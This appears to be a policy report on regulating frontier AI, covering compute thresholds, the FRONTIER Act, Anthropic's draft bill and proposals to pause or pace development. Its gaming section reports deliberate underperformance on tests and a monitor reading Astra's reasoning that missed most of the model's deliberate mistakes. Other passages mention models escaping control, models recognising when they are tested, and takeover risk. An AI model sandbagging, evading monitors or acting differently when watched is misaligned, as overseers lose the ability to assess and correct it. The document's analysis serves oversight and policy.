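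The bill's coverage would also shrink unless companies kept using more computation. The Under Secretary could raise the limit of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations one year could be matched the next with about 7 × 10^25, which is below the limit, so the bill would place no obligations on the developer for training the later model.

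A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government would then have its own evidence about a model instead of depending mainly on the company's.

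### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent testing and give the government authority to block or delay dangerous releases, Quartz (2026) reported. A confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, defined that authority narrowly.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would allow a model to be suspended only for a foreseeable and imminent danger involving more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to take its case to a federal court.

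This reverses the burden of proof in a precautionary rule, because a government that can't prove the danger must let the release go ahead.

| | Precautionary rule | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show what | Developer must show that the model is below the threshold | Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend the finding if challenged | Commerce must persuade a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
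| While the evidence is unclear | Safeguards apply | Commerce can suspend the model on a preliminary determination | The developer can go ahead unless the court intervenes |

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but government lawyers with the same mixed test results would have struggled to prove an imminent risk.

OpenAI had full access to Astra and still took 25 days to conclude that the model was Critical. The Commerce Department would have had to make its case with less information, and Anthropic's draft would not have required the developer to wait.

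The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, so neither bill would create a safety margin. In the first worked example, danger begins at 60 points and a cautious developer acts at 32, but a government that has to show imminent danger could act only near 60. Officials also could not use either power merely because a developer had crossed its AI research threshold, as Anthropic said it had in November.

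Making the government prove its case in court protects against mistakes and abuse. A forced halt could cost a company billions and deprive the public of a useful product, and an administration could use the power against a company it disliked. But a hearing makes more sense for a long suspension than for the first few weeks, when waiting may do irreversible harm. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

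Critics also attacked how the draft treated evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and whom the companies they checked could pay. Stanciuc quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as warning that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company promised to rewrite only the part that would override state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

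### Federal override of state laws

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so Trump has also urged Congress to pass a law that would. Congress does not seem to have done so as of early December 2026.

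An earlier version of the House bill would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would override state laws so broadly that it was worse than nothing.

The FRONTIER Act narrows the override to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors say it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's whistleblower protections might survive because they aren't on the list. The Canary Institute warns that the override isn't tied to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the bill's transparency rules, states still couldn't enforce their own.

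Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas. In June, the company had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Critics of the draft say it would have replaced the state laws with a federal law too weak to meet that condition.

### Who can check a threshold decision

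| | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| California officials | Published frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Sue over broken commitments or false statements |
| New York's new office | Company disclosures and incident reports | Write rules and evaluate large developers |
| Courts | Evidence that the two sides present | Decide whether a company broke the law |
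| Employees | Often the full test results | Report dangers or violations, with legal protection in California for staff who handle these risks |
| Auditors under the accord | Not specified in the published deadlines | Not specified |
| Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Auditors report on compliance; verifiers also judge adequacy and refer emergencies |

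Employees currently have the best view of a threshold decision because they know which tests the company ran, how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities and who disagreed with the result. But an employee who thinks a threshold is somewhat too high may have neither a violation nor a substantial danger to report. Courts are in the weakest position because they depend on an attorney general to bring a case, and private citizens can't sue under the New York law.

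In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR deeper access than either state law requires for any outsider. The FRONTIER Act would make such access a right. Developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, which could favour lenient ones. To prevent this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

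### The case for leaving thresholds to companies

Anthropic supported SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in an earlier California bill, SB 1047. The case for disclosure is strongest where the science is least developed. Anthropic couldn't measure its own sixfold buffer, and Google DeepMind's models outgrew most of its cyber tests within months. If a legislature had written the buffer or the tests into law in 2024, it would have been enforcing a number nobody could measure or tests that no longer worked.

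Published frameworks also let developers try different approaches and let regulators compare them, whereas a law that fixed one method too early could stop companies from finding a better one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, across several states and international rules, on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks.

The argument is convincing about test scores but much less so about who should get the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic itself warned that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety. The same incentives affect where a company sets its threshold and when it raises it. Even with the science developers already have, lawmakers could let a company choose its own threshold but require it to state how much margin it allows for test error, missed ability and growth.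 They could also require a company to give 30 days' notice before raising a threshold. California now allows it to explain the change up to 30 days afterwards.

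## Proposals for pauses set from outside the companies

American state laws leave each developer to choose its own capability thresholds. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to hand some or all of that choice to auditors, regulators or a group of developers acting together. Under some of these proposals, a company would have to stop because a rival's model had failed a test.

### Coordinated pausing

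In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first policy, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described a scheme in which one dangerous model would halt work on similar models at every participating company. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
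3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They can't do this once anyone can download the weights, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the tests for resuming harder than those that triggered the pause. Otherwise a model that had failed narrowly might pass the second time by luck.

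They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the authority.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | Outside auditor | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
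| Legal requirement | Outside auditor | Regulator | Regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought that the shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and that the law should eventually require pauses. A contract to pause would be hard to enforce, because courts often can't force a company to keep its promise, and a developer with a very profitable model could pay the penalty and carry on.

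Requiring every developer to pause when any one developer's tests raise an alarm makes needless pauses more common and missed dangers rarer. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each developer's tests have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. Acting alone, each would pause needlessly about once a decade. If all five must pause together, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%. But if the models are dangerous and each developer's tests miss the danger 30% of the time, the chance that all five miss it is only about 0.2%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. A shared auditor using the same tests on every model would often make the same mistake five times, which would remove much of this protection.

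The scheme does not define how dangerous a result must be or which models count as similar, and these definitions would decide most disputes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, which would have been an obvious trigger. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would then have had to judge whether their own models were similar to Astra without knowing its design.

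A company might also trigger a pause dishonestly, to catch up with the leaders or hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett expect transparent tests and whistleblower protection to make this risky, since several teams would have to take part in the deception.

They regard competition law as one of the main obstacles. An agreement between competitors to stop developing or selling a product can look like a cartel. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade in the United States. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could lower the legal risk by making separate commitments without discussing them, or by having an auditor relay the test results so that they never discuss pausing with one another. Neither author is an antitrust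 specialist, and they recommend getting a legal opinion. A law that requires the pause would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would not be making an agreement with one another.

### The letter on pacing the frontier

Nearly three years later, many of the people who build these models asked the US government to help prepare for a slowdown. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324. The letter asks the government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

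The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. A tally reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

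The letter attracted many signatories partly because its wording commits them to little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, criticized the letter for "softpedaling" and wanted it to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. thezvi agreed that this would be better, but thought many fewer people would have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

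Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, also find "pacing" too vague to act on. Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they propose an if-then rule like those in company frameworks, but for the whole industry. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a threshold was crossed, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Fist and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should be, but many of their 23 recommendations are meant to help the government understand automated research and its risks.

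### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose model Lifland used to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delays, responded to the letter about a week later with *How to pace the US frontier*. It presents four ideas for specific rules, which the group calls tentative. In all four, the federal government would have the legal authority and outsiders would do most of the checking.

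| Option | Proposed number | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving models | 100% of computing power goes to outside customers | Auditors inside the companies; whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | Auditors with extensive internal access |
| Only older models for AI research | Training finished at least nine months earlier | Auditors who can see what the models are doing |
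| Cap on assessed risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month per company | Several outside assessors with the access of an employee |

The group would introduce them roughly in this order, choosing either the second or the third. The first would let a company run its existing models for customers but not train new ones. The government could start it almost immediately because it is easy to describe. Researchers could still find more efficient ways to run models, and a company could stockpile training data for when the pause ended.

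A minimum-shares rule would have a company with 100,000 chips use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for making its models more capable. Customers would keep paying, so companies would lose less revenue than if they shut the chips down. To prevent the chips reserved for customers from indirectly supporting training, companies would have to agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by other companies' AI.

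Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since much research does both. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the share set aside for safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would do all the work and give the benefits to its competitors. But researchers might then avoid experiments on their company's best methods, which are often the ones that most need study. The group would set the share at about 5% at first and increase it only once the research proved useful.

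**Older models.** The nine-month rule is a much stronger version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic later announced, and three times as long as the longest wait in Amodei's proposed law. Effective compute grows about 14-fold in nine months by Anthropic's 2024 estimate, so researchers would work with much weaker assistants. Companies would also tend to release models to the public before using them to build successors, the opposite of what happens under a release pause. The rule has more effect when progress is faster, so sceptics of runaway progress should mind it less.

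AI Futures Project considers a **cap on risk** the best option if the government can run it well. Assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike the other rules, a cap would let a company go faster if it became safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor.

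The 1% comes from an illustration. Suppose that moving at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. The group supposes that careful regulation could cut this to about 40% without losing the lead to China. With three companies, each adding 1% a month, the total over 18 months is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

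This matches the target only if the period still lasts 18 months. If regulation extended it to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a cap of roughly 0.6% a month. A longer slowdown therefore needs a lower monthly limit to keep total risk the same.

The group calls 1% enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion standard in aviation. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure the risk. Regulators can check an aviation estimate against millions of flights. But if an assessor put the monthly risk of catastrophe at 1% when it was really 3%, there would still be about a 69% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first year. The project notes that METR's existing assessments contain no numerical risk estimates. METR could later give only a wide range for Anthropic's speedup, even though speedup is much easier to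 measure than the chance of a takeover.

### Pausing early or late

A country that can pause only for a limited time has to decide when to do so. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed case for pausing late. He advises moving quickly until the dangerous system exists, then pausing before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth").

The argument starts from the cost of delay. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by ending disease and ageing. Building it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

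(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Waiting is still worthwhile if it makes the launch safer fast enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after the system exists, when researchers can examine the real thing and use its abilities in their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

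These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, while Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, thinks they should carry a lot of weight. Carlsmith compares the benefit of a year's delay with the risks of waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year, and the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe might be 0.1%. On those figures, a further year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. Carlsmith thinks several years of delay would probably be worthwhile in a world that could coordinate well.

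In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) objects that a late pause may never happen, because AI able to do most jobs would be so profitable that companies would fight any attempt to stop. Such AI would also speed up work on capabilities more than safety, because AI improves fastest at tasks with measurable results. And if a small team with a good model could do the research of a large laboratory, governments would struggle to find secret projects. Dickens concedes that mass unemployment might make the public demand a pause, which could outweigh the commercial pressure.

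On the invented scale from the first worked example, where danger begins at 60 points, an early pause begins when a model scores 32 and a late one when it scores 55.

| | Early pause, at 32 | Late pause, at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accurate, progress steady | 28 points to spare | 5 points to spare |
| Tests read 10 points too low | 18 points to spare | 5 points past danger |
| A training run takes a model from just below the trigger to 10 points above it | 18 points to spare | 5 points past danger |
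| Both | 8 points to spare | 15 points past danger |

The early pause is safe in every row, but it has a drawback not shown in the table. Suppose rivals will catch up after a year, so the country can pause for only 12 months. If it uses all 12 at 32, researchers spend the year working on models that are far from dangerous. Progress then resumes at 3 points a month and reaches 60 in a little over nine months, when the country can no longer pause. The late pause also gives researchers a year, but they spend it working on a model that closely resembles the dangerous one.

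The case for waiting rather than pausing early is therefore stronger the steadier progress is and the more accurate the tests are. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time, and a system with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can barely distinguish these two. They still help in his model because they are repeated and the decision-maker responds to failures. They would help much less if a system could recognise when it was being tested and behave well.

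A late pause also depends on researchers being able to contain the system while they study it. An unreleased research model under test did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Someone could also steal such a model from a developer's servers during the pause.

When a country should pause also depends on how far behind its rivals are. If they are close behind and still racing, it has little time for delay and more reason to save that time for the end. If they are far behind, or have joined the pause, it can stop early and still have time later. This explains part of the disagreement over when to pause, because many supporters of an immediate pause have an international agreement in mind. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a path on which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which is long enough that they would not need to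 save every month for the last stage.

AI Futures Project takes a middle position on timing. All its members would slow development aggressively at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think an aggressive slowdown now would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. But they all want a moderate trial slowdown immediately, partly because officials who wait for the milestone may still be debating whether it has arrived when AI passes the next one.

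A fixed share of computing power is a poor match for the argument for pausing late. By the group's own account, most of the extra time would come while models are still fairly weak, when it is least useful. The cap on risk would concentrate the delay where the danger is greatest, but only if assessors could detect it. Instead of a single pause, Carlsmith would have regulators check safety before each new level of capability, using standards that can change as rivals catch up.

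### Foreign competition

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would use the time to catch up. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this worry was overblown. They expected pauses to be short and American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China. They also believed that Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models because the Communist Party might react badly. This last reason now looks weaker, since AI Futures Project puts China only four to eight months behind the United States.

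The project nevertheless thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, so a pause would slow China too. The United States could also resume if it were about to lose its lead. Better security might lengthen the lead, because a rival may steal the models of a company that races ahead with poor protection. This argument is much stronger for a pause of several months than for one of several years, and it depends on officials noticing in time that the lead is nearly gone.

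Better algorithms make a long pause harder to sustain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Newer estimates of the rate are higher. If efficiency improved 20-fold a year, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's author expected for 2026, the first project would need only about nine months. Progress would probably slow during a pause because fewer people would have the chips to test new ideas, but some research could continue in secret, since governments can find a data centre far more easily than a hidden research team.

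An international pause would remove the race, but nobody neutral could decide when it should end. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's confidential safety case without passing it to competitors. Carlsmith points out that an international body would probably employ people from rival states, so a government that submitted its safety case would have to assume that its secrets had leaked. Countries might find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on a threshold for starting again.

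### Gaming and political misuse

Companies have a reason to look good on any measure used to regulate them. Developers could train models to pass the tests that trigger a coordinated pause, or make them do badly on tests of AI research so that regulators would not tighten the limits. AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect deliberate underperformance by training the models further on research tasks and by using AI to search the company's work for evidence. A month later, OpenAI found that the monitor reading Astra's reasoning missed most of the model's deliberate mistakes, which gives some reason to doubt that expectation. The project's methods are more thorough, but they require access that no American law yet gives outsiders.

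Companies could also obey a pause and still prepare for a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers restricted to small models might keep improving their techniques, then combine them all in the first large training run. Regulators could make the jump smaller by letting developers increase computing power in stages, with tests at each stage.

The opposite worry is that officials would abuse the power to stop a company, so Fist and colleagues reject policies that would create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. The government had already shown that it could interrupt a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

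The AI Futures Project accepts that its preferred option is the most exposed to political and company pressure. An assessor who inflated one company's risk to please a minister could call the estimate a matter of judgement, and nobody could prove otherwise. Companies would likewise press for low estimates. The project argues, however, that shares of computing power apply to every company alike, and that an auditor who ignored a breach would be easier to catch.

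Equal percentages can still affect companies unequally. A company with hundreds of millions of users might already use most of its chips to serve them, while one that mainly does research would have to find new customers or leave chips idle. Officials who knew this could choose a percentage that hurt one company and spared another. But the percentage would be published and apply to everyone, so courts and rivals could challenge it more easily than an assessor's opinion.
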